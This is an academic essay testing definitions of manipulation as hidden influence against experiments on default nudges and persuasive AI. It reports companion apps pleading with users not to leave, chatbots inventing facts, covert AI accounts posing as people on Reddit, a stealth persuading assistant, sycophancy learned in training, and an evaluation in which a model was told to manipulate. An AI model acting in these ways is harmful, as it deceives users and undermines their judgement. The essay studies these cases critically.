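Announcing a gerrymander does little to weaken it, because the effect of a new district map doesn't depend on what voters know. Knowledge is supposed to weaken an influence on a person's own decision. In their argument from authorship, Susser and colleagues assume that anyone who knows about such an influence can weigh it like any other consideration, and so remains the author of her decision.

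Whether an influence loses its force once people know about it is a psychological question, and the definition of manipulation as hidden influence doesn't depend on the answer. Eavesdropping is secret listening by definition, even if the speakers would have said the same things knowing someone was listening. Similarly, hidden influence could be manipulation even if people would act the same way after being told about it. Finding that an influence still works after disclosure therefore wouldn't refute the definition, but it could weaken the argument from authorship, the main reason Susser and colleagues give for caring whether an influence is hidden. If people who know about an influence often respond to it just as they would have in ignorance, knowing about it may not give them back control of the decision.

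On a weaker reading, the claim is that knowing about an influence gives people a chance to allow for it, which hardly anyone would deny. On a stronger reading, that knowledge is enough to make whatever they then decide their own decision. Susser and colleagues need the stronger reading, because they conclude that an influence the target knows about is never manipulation.

### Two tests based on disclosure

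In *Deception Unraveled* (2005), Alan Strudler describes manipulation as setting off a chain of events that changes someone's behaviour as intended, but "only because the person is unaware of that chain". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which quotes the passage, he offers this as a sufficient condition, not a complete account. Susser and colleagues require only that an influence be hidden, whereas Strudler's condition is met only if the influence also works *because* it is hidden.

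Suppose Omar is buying a theatre ticket online, and the theatre has set its website to add a three-pound donation unless he unticks a box. If he doesn't notice the box and would have unticked it, he donates only because he is unaware of it, and Strudler's condition holds. If he doesn't notice it but would gladly have given the money, the influence is still hidden, but the condition fails. If he sees the box but leaves it ticked because unticking it would make him feel mean, the influence isn't hidden from him.

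Strudler's condition has the attraction of being testable. The theatre could point out the box to half its customers and see how many still donate. But the condition seems too broad. When a chess player offers a pawn, her opponent may take it only because he hasn't seen the trap behind it. She has changed his behaviour in the way Strudler describes, yet few people would say she manipulated him.

Dowding and Oprea proposed a different test in 2024. It applies to influence that works by arranging a situation without giving the target any evident reason, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level or a supermarket sells its eye-level shelves to the highest bidder. Dowding and Oprea regard all such influence as at least slightly manipulative if nobody discloses it. To judge how manipulative it is, they imagine the statement the influencer would make if she meant to give the target relevant and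 truthful information. They then consider how embarrassed she would be to make it, and whether the target would feel manipulated on hearing it. The cafeteria could say without embarrassment that it wants people to eat more fruit. The supermarket would probably be embarrassed to tell shoppers that a manufacturer had paid to have its products placed at eye level.

For Dowding and Oprea, whether an influence is manipulative doesn't depend on whether it would still work after disclosure. A shopper who learns that the shelves were arranged to influence her may resent the arrangement and still reach for the nearest cereal. They take her resentment as a sign of manipulation. Strudler's condition concerns whether the influence worked because she didn't know about it, and her taking the cereal anyway suggests that it didn't.

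An influencer's embarrassment is an unreliable guide to manipulation, however. Dowding and Oprea think a party is unlikely to announce that it has redrawn districts to win more seats, but David Lewis said almost exactly that in North Carolina. Judged by embarrassment, a shameless influencer would seem less manipulative than a shy one who did the same thing. The target's reaction is a better measure, since North Carolina's Democrats could resent the map no matter how proud Lewis was of it.

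### Defaults that people know about

Most experiments on disclosure concern nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced this term for changes in how people encounter a choice that predictably alter what they do, without forbidding any options or significantly changing their incentives. Researchers have mainly studied defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "typically work best in the dark".

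Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested this suggestion on alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times*, whose average age was about fifty. (The paper gives the number of participants as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another.) Participants filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a form on which people state what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. They chose a general goal, then decided whether to accept or decline each of five treatments, such as dialysis or a feeding tube, or leave the decision to someone else. The researchers had already ticked the answers that favoured comfort on some forms and those that favoured a longer life on others.

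The researchers warned some participants about the default before they began and told the others only after they had finished. In the warning, the researchers explained what a default is, described both versions of the form, and said that they had divided participants between the two. Everyone then filled in a second form with no default. The table gives the percentage who chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

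| | Default favoured comfort | Default favoured longer life | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9 | 30.2 | 16.7 |
| First form, with warning | 50.7 | 41.2 | 9.5 |
| Second form, told after the first | 47.3 | 36.3 | 11.0 |
| Second form, warned from the start | 53.8 | 45.4 | 8.4 |

The warning removed roughly two fifths of the default's effect on the first form. Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise that the default still had some effect, but among the people they had warned, it was statistically significant only for the average and for dialysis, not for the other four treatments. The default had no effect on the general goal, with or without a warning. More than three quarters of participants chose comfort as their goal whatever the default was.

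The warning also affected one default more than the other. It raised the share choosing comfort by about four percentage points when the form favoured comfort, and by eleven when the form favoured a longer life. Most participants wanted comfort in general, so they may have resisted the default that conflicted with that goal and accepted the one that agreed with it. The warning also reduced the number of people who left the decision to someone else. These differences may partly be due to chance, but Susser and colleagues would expect them if people take an influence into account once they know about it.

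David Hagmann, one of the researchers, went further in Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the study, saying that nudges "are effective not because they are deceptive". That seems true of the part of the effect that remained after the warning, but the rest apparently depended on people not knowing about the default. By Strudler's condition, the unannounced default manipulated perhaps seven people in every hundred, though it is impossible to tell from the data who they were.

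In a laboratory experiment published in 2018, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues set a default contribution towards reducing carbon emissions. They told some participants that the default might influence them, others what its purpose was, and others both. The default raised contributions, and none of the three disclosures significantly changed its effect. The researchers also found no evidence that the result depended on reactance, people's tendency to resist threats to their freedom of choice. However, disclosure may have made a difference that the experiment failed to detect, and an earlier version of the paper called the findings on the first disclosure "somewhat inconclusive".

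Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2023), in *'Fear of the Light'?*, pooled 114 comparisons between disclosed and undisclosed nudges, from 19 publications with 20,988 participants. On average, the disclosed nudges were more effective by 0.04 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.08), so the difference was tiny if it existed at all. The published version, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (2025), covers 117 effects from 23 publications and reports that disclosure had a positive effect on behaviour but no effect on other outcomes.

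Disclosure may still strengthen some nudges and weaken others, since the results in the 2023 analysis varied far more than chance would explain. Defaults accounted for 88 per cent of the effects in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, and all but two of the studies took place in a laboratory or online. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about flattery, guilt trips or advertising, which are much more typical examples of manipulation.

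Michaelsen, in *Transparency and nudging*, points out that nearly all the experiments disclose a nudge by showing people a message about it. Some people may not read the message, and those who do may learn more than the fact that they are being nudged. If it explains that the default is there to protect the climate, it also gives them a reason to accept the default. *Combining Defaults and Transparency Information to Increase Policy Compliance* reports an online experiment in which the default and the information each had an effect of its own. *Transparent by choice* reports that people comply more with digital defaults when whoever set them volunteers the purpose. In these cases, a nudge may seem to keep its force after disclosure partly because the disclosure itself persuades people.

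### Messages labelled as written by AI

A label saying that an AI system wrote a message discloses only the source. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested such labels in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, although almost 95 per cent of the people who saw a label believed it.

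Boissin, Costello and colleagues found much the same for conversations in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025). A chatbot used facts and evidence to argue with nearly a thousand people about conspiracy theories or other poorly supported beliefs they held. It reduced their confidence whether the researchers had introduced it as an AI tool or as a human expert, with no significant difference in the effect.

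Labels can still affect how much people like a message. In *Working With AI to Persuade* (2023), Karinshak, Liu and colleagues found that people preferred pro-vaccination messages by the language model GPT-3 to official ones, but disliked messages that carried an AI label. This is consistent with the later results, because people can think less of a message and still find its arguments convincing.

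None of these experiments seriously challenges Susser and colleagues' account. Everyone in them could read the arguments and see what conclusion they supported, and a good argument is equally good whoever wrote it. In a more relevant experiment, researchers would disclose the method. For instance, they could tell readers that the system had picked the argument most likely to work on someone of their age and politics, whether or not it was the best one.

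### Why an influence might survive disclosure

An influence may go on working after people learn about it for at least three reasons:

- *They endorse it.* Omar notices the donation box and is glad of the reminder.
- *It gives them a good reason.* A patient keeps the answers already ticked on a form because she assumes that experienced doctors chose them.
- *It works despite their awareness.* A shopper knows that £9.99 is meant to seem much less than £10, and it seems much less to her anyway.

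Omar and the patient have taken the influence into account, as Susser and colleagues say people do. Only the shopper's case is a problem for their view, and most experiments can't distinguish it from the other two.

Loewenstein and colleagues came closer than most. Their participants knew that other people had received the opposite default, so they had little reason to treat the ticked answers as a recommendation. On the second form everyone had to enter their answers afresh, so nobody could save effort by leaving the default alone. A difference of 8 to 11 points remained. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the default may have changed how people thought about the choice, so perhaps participants had come to endorse their first answers. But if the default produced that endorsement, it is doubtful that it shows the choice was their own. It would help to ask people what they want before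 they see any default, and then test whether those who disagree with it can choose as if it weren't there.

Cohen argues from more familiar cases that manipulation can work in the open. Doctors sometimes prescribe placebos and tell patients that they are placebos, and there is growing evidence that these still help. However, a patient who takes one presumably wants it to work, and it changes her symptoms rather than a decision. Cohen also cites the attractive sales representatives whom drug companies send to doctors. The doctors know precisely what the representatives want, yet the companies keep paying for the charm, from which Cohen infers that it works. He is probably right, but the representatives also bring information about the drugs, and a doctor may know what they want without realising how much they are swaying her.

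Anchoring is a clearer case. Timothy Wilson and colleagues found in 1996 that arbitrary numbers pulled people's estimates towards them even after the researchers had warned people about this effect. An arbitrary number is no reason for an estimate, and nobody trying to be accurate would endorse its influence. Susser and colleagues could reply that these people knew about anchoring but couldn't feel it happening, so the influence was still hidden when it mattered. But they would then have to give up their answer to Sunstein, that a smoker's rough understanding of graphic warnings is enough, because people who have just heard about anchoring understand it at least that well. If openness requires people to notice the pull itself, very few disclosures could make a hidden influence open.

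## What do these definitions say about persuasive AI systems?

In most of the examples so far, the influencer is a person or group with a plan, such as a caller who lies about polling places or a party that redraws an electoral map. A chatbot may change someone's mind about a tax without having a plan, and its makers may not know which features of its output were persuasive. We have to ask who the manipulator could be before we apply the definitions to such a system.

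### Who is the manipulator?

Goodin's definition requires a deceiver, Ware's requires a responsible moral agent, and Susser and colleagues' requires someone who intends the influence to be hidden. Sometimes such a person is easy to find. If an insurer tells its chatbot to recommend the insurer's own policies and not to disclose the instruction, the insurer is the manipulator and the chatbot is its tool. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) suggests that when people complain that algorithms manipulate them, they may mean only that someone is using the algorithms to do so.

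A manipulator is harder to find when a system has merely learned what works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications on a platform's users and keeps whatever increases purchases or time spent. The algorithm may end up using methods that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them, although nobody did. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that developers often train language models to imitate human data. People flatter and wheedle in much of what they write, so the models can pick up manipulative methods from it.

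One could say that manipulation needs no intent. The algorithm would then count as manipulative, as expected, but so, it seems, would the weather, since sunshine can improve people's mood and change what they buy without their noticing. A supporter could add that the influence must be there because of its effect on people. This would include the algorithm, which keeps a notification because it brought users back, and exclude sunshine, whose effect on shoppers doesn't explain why it occurs.

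The opposite view is that manipulation requires intent. Two shopping apps could then show a customer the same misleading countdown, and only the app whose marketing manager had thought of the countdown would be an instrument of manipulation. Some other words also require intent, which gives this view some support. A roof tile that falls on someone, for example, has not assaulted him. But the view may exclude some manipulation by people. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, yet her generosity seems manipulative.

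Some views are intermediate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can reserve manipulation proper for agents with intentions but allow that technologies manipulate in a looser sense, an idea it links to Jessica Pepp and her co-authors, or that they exert what Sven Nyholm calls "manipulation-like" influences. Biologists similarly say that some orchids deceive male wasps by resembling females. The orchids have no intentions, but they have this resemblance because it fools wasps. The looser sense may be good enough for describing the algorithm, but it's less useful for deciding whom to blame, because people don't blame orchids for deceiving wasps.

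Blame is easier to assign if we trace the manipulation to careless design. Marcia Baron holds that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what he wants, with "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". A company that sets an algorithm to maximise the time people spend on its platform, and never checks how the algorithm does it, fits this description well. The company would also be a manipulator on Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence.

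Goodin can't easily adopt this solution, because failing to check something isn't deceiving anyone. Ware's fourth condition looks more suitable, but he excuses influencers for structuring they did not know about, so a company would have a better excuse the less it looked into its own product. Ware could fix this by excusing only reasonable ignorance, much as he already excuses only results that a reasonable person could not have foreseen.

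### True arguments and invented facts

The first case is a chatbot that says what it is and which side it is on, and then makes only true claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of how chatbots persuade when they argue about politics. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement again. The researchers told each model to argue for one side of one of 707 issues, using one of eight randomly chosen strategies. Control groups had no persuasive conversation.

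The most effective strategy, supplying facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two more psychological strategies did worse than that plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a technique that campaigners use on doorsteps. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point, whichever method the researchers used. Facts therefore did more than tailoring in these conversations, though Susser and colleagues' worry that information technology makes it easy to find and exploit people's weaknesses may be true of advertising.

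None of the three definitions makes the honest chatbot a manipulator. It changes people's opinions, and so acts against their putative will on the but-for reading, but it does this openly and without deceiving them. It selects its facts, as the Willie Horton advertisement did, but people expect a declared advocate to leave out the other side's case.

Under these definitions, whether a chatbot manipulates also doesn't depend on how persuasive it is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than highly paid expert persuaders, some of them elite debaters, across 18,978 conversations. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found, in a less even contest, that every chatbot moved opinion on immigration more than a human advocate did in a video of a minute or less. Someone may reasonably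 fear a machine that can out-argue anybody, but that is not a fear of manipulation as Goodin, Ware or Susser and colleagues define it.

It matters a good deal, however, that the chatbot discloses that it aims to persuade as well as that it is an AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an everyday AI assistant and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 of them at random. For the next eight weeks, some people's assistant argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. The others had an unmodified assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

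Everyone in this experiment knew they were talking to an AI system, but the stealth group didn't know it was trying to change their minds. By Susser and colleagues' definition, the researchers therefore used a hidden influence on that group, even if every argument was true. The case resembles that of the friends who secretly planted articles about calories. The hidden influence was also much weaker than the open one. It moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36.

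The stealth assistant mostly lacked opportunities to persuade, since 40 per cent of the people assigned to it never had a conversation in which basic income came up, so its results don't show that concealment makes arguments weaker. When people do discuss a subject with a chatbot, telling them about its aims can weaken its effect, whereas the AI labels discussed earlier did not. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports this result for disclosing persuasive intent. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) cut the shift in people's beliefs by 78 per cent by exposing a chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation.

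A chatbot can disclose its aim but still invent some of its facts, without anyone asking it to. An automated fact-checker rated 81 per cent of the claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments as accurate, but the more persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78 per cent were accurate.

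On the narrow sense of deception, the answer to Goodin's first question depends on what the people running the chatbot intended. A campaign that orders it to make up statistics deceives voters, while one that asks for facts and unexpectedly gets some false claims has made a mistake. A third campaign might know that asking for facts makes the chatbot less accurate, but do it anyway to win more votes. It doesn't exactly intend voters to believe anything false, but it is content that they will. Goodin's test gives no clear answer in this case, whereas Baron's notion of recklessness fits it exactly.

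Ware's definition handles this campaign better. By making false claims, the campaign controls what voters know about the alternatives, which counts as structuring even in the narrow sense. The campaign also knows what it is doing. But it might argue that voters who didn't check the claims were negligent, because a notice under the chat window warned them that the chatbot can make mistakes. That would be a poor excuse if the voters had heard 25 claims in a few minutes.

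Susser and colleagues would count the invented facts as a hidden influence, like the dealership manager's bluff, as long as somebody meant the falsehoods to go unnoticed.

It is also unclear whether the fabricated claims made any difference. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model told to use facts. If voters would have changed their minds anyway after an honest conversation, one might say the lies did not manipulate them. But the experiment was a weak test of lying, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

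*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), by contrast, reports that models permitted to lie could raise people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, but that instructing them to provide only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to raise it. Presumably there are enough facts to support either side of most policy debates, but not to support most conspiracy theories. Whether invented facts are what persuades people therefore depends on what the chatbot is arguing for.

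### Bots that posed as people

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their summary of the study, reports that language models drafted sixteen replies to each post, another model picked one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a delay of about 15 minutes. For some posts, a model had also guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier writing.

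Replies that used these guesses won a delta 18 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for replies that didn't, so the guesses made little or no difference. A third group of replies, from a model trained on the forum's successful comments, won one 9 per cent of the time. Human replies won one 3 per cent of the time, but the comparison is rough because the researchers did not assign human replies at random. They also dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts because those posts had since disappeared.

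No user publicly voiced suspicion of the accounts. When the moderators learned of the experiment, they told members, "We think this was wrong" (quoted in Live Science, *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*). Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

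The researchers are clearly responsible here, since they read every comment before it was posted. They let people believe they were debating other members, so the answer to Goodin's first question is yes. The answer to his second is also yes for anyone who changed their mind because of a bot, if we treat holding an opinion as a kind of choice. Susser and colleagues would also count this as manipulation, because the bots, like the restaurant owner's cousin, violated an assumption that people relied on. Whether Ware's definition applies again depends on how we read "structuring". The researchers hid who was speaking, which is not information about the opinions themselves, so they structured the members' alternatives only in the wide sense.

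A defender of the researchers could say that members came for arguments and got good ones. The experiments with AI labels suggest that many members would have found the same arguments convincing from a declared bot. If so, the influence could have worked without being hidden, and it doesn't meet Strudler's condition for manipulation. This defense is weaker against Goodin's two questions, which concern the interference as a whole. He doesn't require that the deceptive part be what changed the person's mind.

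A reader persuaded by a sound argument about teachers' pay can complain that the bot that wrote it posed as a person, but that seems a different complaint from having been manipulated into a view. It would be different if the bot had written that twenty years as a teacher had shown it what unequal pay does to a school. The reader would then have changed her mind because of experience the bot never had.

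### Companion apps at goodbye

Companion apps offer continuing friendship or romance with a chatbot. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six of them respond when a user wants to leave. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is meant to support mental health, never used one.

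The researchers then tried these tactics on 1,161 people, each of whom had talked for fifteen minutes to a companion called Jessie. People who received a polite farewell stayed for an average of 16 seconds. Those who read "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" stayed for 42 seconds. The most effective message was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept people for 98 seconds.

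Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and all the tactics made people angry enough to write back. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people went on talking. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that about three quarters of the users had repeated that they were leaving.

The plea is an open attempt to guilt-trip the user. The user knows where it comes from and what it is for, so it doesn't meet Ware's third condition, and the influence isn't hidden in Susser and colleagues' sense. They could object that users don't know the plea helps the company make money, but most people can guess why a company would want them to stay.

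Under Goodin's definition, whether a message is manipulative depends on the user. "I need you" is presumably false, but it deceives only someone who believes it. One participant, who replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", was clearly not deceived, but a lonely person who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might be.

All three definitions give more reason to condemn the promise of one more thing than the plea. The researchers had written the line in advance, so Jessie had nothing in particular to tell anyone. People who stayed to hear more did so because of a false belief, and they couldn't see the trick until it had worked. Users seem to have reacted the other way. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that such tactics made the app seem more manipulative and made people more inclined to abandon it, and that needy or coercive language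 drew the strongest negative reactions. This is some evidence that ordinary people do not think manipulation has to be hidden, at least when software is doing it.

It is also unclear who, if anyone, chose these tactics. De Freitas and colleagues suspect the companies, which earn more when people stay longer, and the absence of such tactics in Flourish fits that explanation. But their audit did not examine why the apps wrote what they did. A model trained on enough romantic fiction might beg people to stay without being told to. After the audit, though, a company can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen this behavior, so Ware's excuse for unforeseeable results no longer applies.

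The following table assumes that whoever runs each system wants it to influence people and that it succeeds.

| | Goodin | Ware | Susser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that discloses its aim and gives true arguments | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Chatbot that discloses its aim and gives invented facts | Manipulation, if someone meant to mislead | Manipulation, unless the operator didn't know or the user was negligent | Manipulation, if someone meant the falsehoods to go unnoticed |
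| Undisclosed bot posing as a person | Manipulation | Manipulation only in the wide sense of "structuring" | Manipulation |
| Companion app that pleads at goodbye | Manipulation only if the user believes the plea | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |

### What a randomized trial shows about putative will

The but-for reading depends on what a person would have chosen otherwise, which nobody can observe. Researchers usually address this with a randomized trial, but trials provide less information about individuals than one might expect.

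Suppose researchers have a chatbot try to persuade half of a large sample to support a ballot measure. Afterwards, 52 per cent of the people who talked to it support the measure, compared with 40 per cent of the control group. The chatbot turned at least 12 per cent of people towards the measure, and more than that if it also put some people off. The table gives the two extreme possibilities, as percentages of the sample.

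| | Fewest people turned towards it | Most people turned towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Would support the measure either way | 40 | 0 |
| Would support it only after the conversation | 12 | 52 |
| Would support it only without the conversation | 0 | 40 |
| Would oppose it either way | 48 | 8 |

In both columns, support is 52 per cent with the conversation (the first two rows) and 40 per cent without it (the first and third). We can therefore conclude from the trial that the chatbot turned at least 12 per cent and at most 52 per cent of people towards the measure. The upper figure is far-fetched, since the chatbot would have had to repel everyone who would otherwise have supported the measure. But some people do react against being lectured by a machine, so the true figure could well be above 12 per cent.

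The trial also can't identify these people. If we pick one supporter at random from the group that talked to the chatbot, the chance that she would not have supported the measure without talking to it is at least 12 in 52, or about 23 per cent, and could be much higher. Asking people's opinions beforehand helps, because few would have changed their minds in ten minutes for no reason, but it doesn't show what they would have thought by election day.

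Velez and colleagues calculated similar figures by treating support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a vote. The open conversation moved the vote by 21 points in the direction the chatbot argued for, so it must have changed the votes of at least about a fifth of people. The stealth assistant moved it by 1 point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. It may have changed hardly any votes, or won over some people and put off nearly as many others.

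Even a perfect list of the people who changed their minds would be enough only for the but-for reading. For the informed reading, we would also need to know whether they would still support the measure with full information. Two chatbots could each raise support from 40 to 52 per cent, one with sound arguments and the other with invented statistics, and the totals would be the same. Ware's first condition also covers a change in someone's reasons. Some people who would support the measure either way may now do so because of something false, and a count of votes would not show that change.

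Randomizing the deception itself would be more informative. Researchers could give one group an honest chatbot and another group a chatbot that argues for the same measure with some false claims, and correct those claims afterwards. The difference between the groups would give a lower bound on the share of people whose minds the false claims changed. This would come closer to Goodin's idea that deception itself bends the will.

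### Is everything an opaque system does covert?

Nobody fully understands how a large language model arrives at its replies, and its users understand least of all. This matters for any definition based on what the target doesn't understand. One might argue as follows:

1. An influence is covert if its target couldn't easily come to understand how it works.
2. Users of a language model couldn't easily come to understand how it works.
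3. Therefore, all of the model's influence on its users is covert.

This argument would count too much influence as covert. If a chatbot correctly tells a cook that her oven is too hot for meringues, and she turns it down, the advice isn't covert. She can't follow what happens in the brain of a friend who tells her the same thing, either. The argument fails because "how it works" refers to the influence in the first step and to the model in the second. The cook doesn't know how the model produced the sentence, but she does know how the sentence led her to turn the oven down.

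Even so, some of what happens inside the system can matter to her. In some of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model draft at least twelve replies at each turn and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. With openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The Zurich researchers' knockout tournament worked similarly. A user who reads the winning reply doesn't know that the system rejected the others or that it didn't select for accuracy. She is in the same position as the woman whose friends chose which articles about alcohol she would see.

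The operator could easily correct this kind of ignorance by telling users, in one sentence, that the system picks whichever reply is most likely to convince them. Users wouldn't need to know anything about neural networks to understand that. So an operator who doesn't tell them is responsible for hiding the influence, and can't use the model's complexity as an excuse.

Sometimes the operator doesn't know about the influence either. Developers often train models on people's judgements of which replies are better, and people like to hear that they are right. Smith and colleagues point out that this training can reward a model for agreeing with its users, and that manipulation may then emerge without any malicious instruction. A man who asks whether to lend his brother money might get the answer he was hoping for and take it for independent advice. He is as unaware of the influence as any target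 of hidden influence, but nobody has hidden it from him, so Susser and colleagues' definition does not apply.

These definitions could drop the requirement of intent, but they would then include Klenk's example of the nurse in the operating theatre. It would be better to extend the requirement to cover people who should have checked for hidden influence. A developer can test whether a model flatters users by giving different advice to people who hope for different answers. If the developer never runs the test, the flattery stays hidden partly because of the developer's neglect, which isn't true of the nurse.

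## Which definitions do AI evaluators and lawmakers use?

Developers who want to test a model for manipulation and legislators who want to ban it both have to decide what counts as manipulation. Most borrow from philosophers, but rarely a whole definition. Evaluators also need scoring rules that a person or a program can apply to a conversation, and these rules often cover things that their definitions leave out.

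### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which later evaluators still cite, set out four dimensions that a definition might use. The first is incentives. A system has an incentive to do something, in this sense, if doing it would increase the reward the system receives in training. Suppose developers reward a video app for the hours people spend watching. The app could recommend what people already like, or it could gradually change what they like so that they watch more. Changing their tastes could increase its reward, so the app has an incentive to do it. Developers could try to hide this incentive by training the app on a deliberately false model in which recommendations never affect anyone's tastes.

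An incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, since a system that has one may never discover how to manipulate anyone, and an untrained system could do so by chance. The second dimension, intent, is meant to separate such accidents from a consistent pattern. On this account, a system intends an effect if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective. There is no agreed way to measure intent yet.

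The third dimension is covertness, which the paper considers a likely prerequisite for manipulation. It argues that someone who knows about an influence is persuaded if she meaningfully assents to it and coerced if she doesn't. This is harsher than Susser and colleagues' view that a person who gives in to an influence she could have resisted has acted on bad reasons. On the paper's view, a father who reluctantly buys an ice cream at his child's tenth request would count as coerced. That conflicts with the definition of coercion the paper takes from Wood, since the child leaves him more than one acceptable option.

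Harm, the last dimension, depends on what would have happened otherwise, as Goodin's putative will does. On one proposal, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. To apply this to the video app, researchers have to estimate how a user's tastes would have changed without the app. But "without the app" could mean random videos, a competitor's recommendations or no videos at all, and the estimate differs for each.

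### Influence without "full awareness or understanding"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation more simply in its glossary, as influence that serves some goal by altering what a person thinks or does "without their full awareness or understanding". This is close to Ware's third condition, but it leaves out his conditions about alternatives and responsibility.

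Unlike Susser and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues don't require anyone to hide the influence. Their definition can therefore cover a model that has learned to flatter its users without its developers noticing, provided the flattery serves some goal. They discuss such cases, including companion apps that were optimised for engagement and ended up encouraging dependence. But the definition also covers the teacher who seats a six-year-old next to a keen reader.

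The word "full" causes more trouble because hardly anyone fully understands why an argument convinced them. Susser and colleagues answer Sunstein that a rough understanding is enough, but that answer doesn't work for a definition that requires full understanding. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the phrase becomes "full awareness or consent", probably through loose wording. That version would count robbery as manipulation, since the victim changes his behaviour without consenting.

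An open guilt trip doesn't count as manipulation if we ignore the word "full". Janice knows what her father is doing when he tells her how frightened he will be. He would be persuading her, because the glossary's entry for persuasion includes emotional appeals. Open nagging isn't manipulation either.

The evidence in the chapter doesn't always match the definition. One table lists experiments as estimates of "model manipulation capabilities", but the results mostly show how far people's beliefs moved. In one experiment, a model's arguments lowered 2,190 people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points. The table describes this effect as arguably beneficial persuasion. Another experiment fits the definition much better. Its 1,506 participants wrote about social media with slanted AI suggestions, fewer than 30 per cent of them detected the slant, and their beliefs moved by 13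 points. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they also discuss influence that some people would regard as neutral or beneficial. Even so, a model could score well on most of these measures without manipulating anyone in the glossary's sense.

### An experiment with 10,101 people

Google DeepMind ran the largest evaluation with "manipulation" in its title, testing its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". A manipulator can do this by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is therefore a special case of manipulation, as it is for Susser and colleagues, but the emphasis on reasoning is closer to Wood's view. The definition is also moralized. Akbulut and colleagues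 use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably because they think that undermining someone's reasoning harms that person even if it has no other bad effects.

They ran nine studies, one on each of three subjects in each of three countries, with 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Participants considered a public policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, or divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. Each gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

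- *Cards.* They turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side.
- *Goal only.* They exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a covert goal of winning them over to one side. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive them.
- *Told to manipulate.* They talked to the model, which had the same kind of covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

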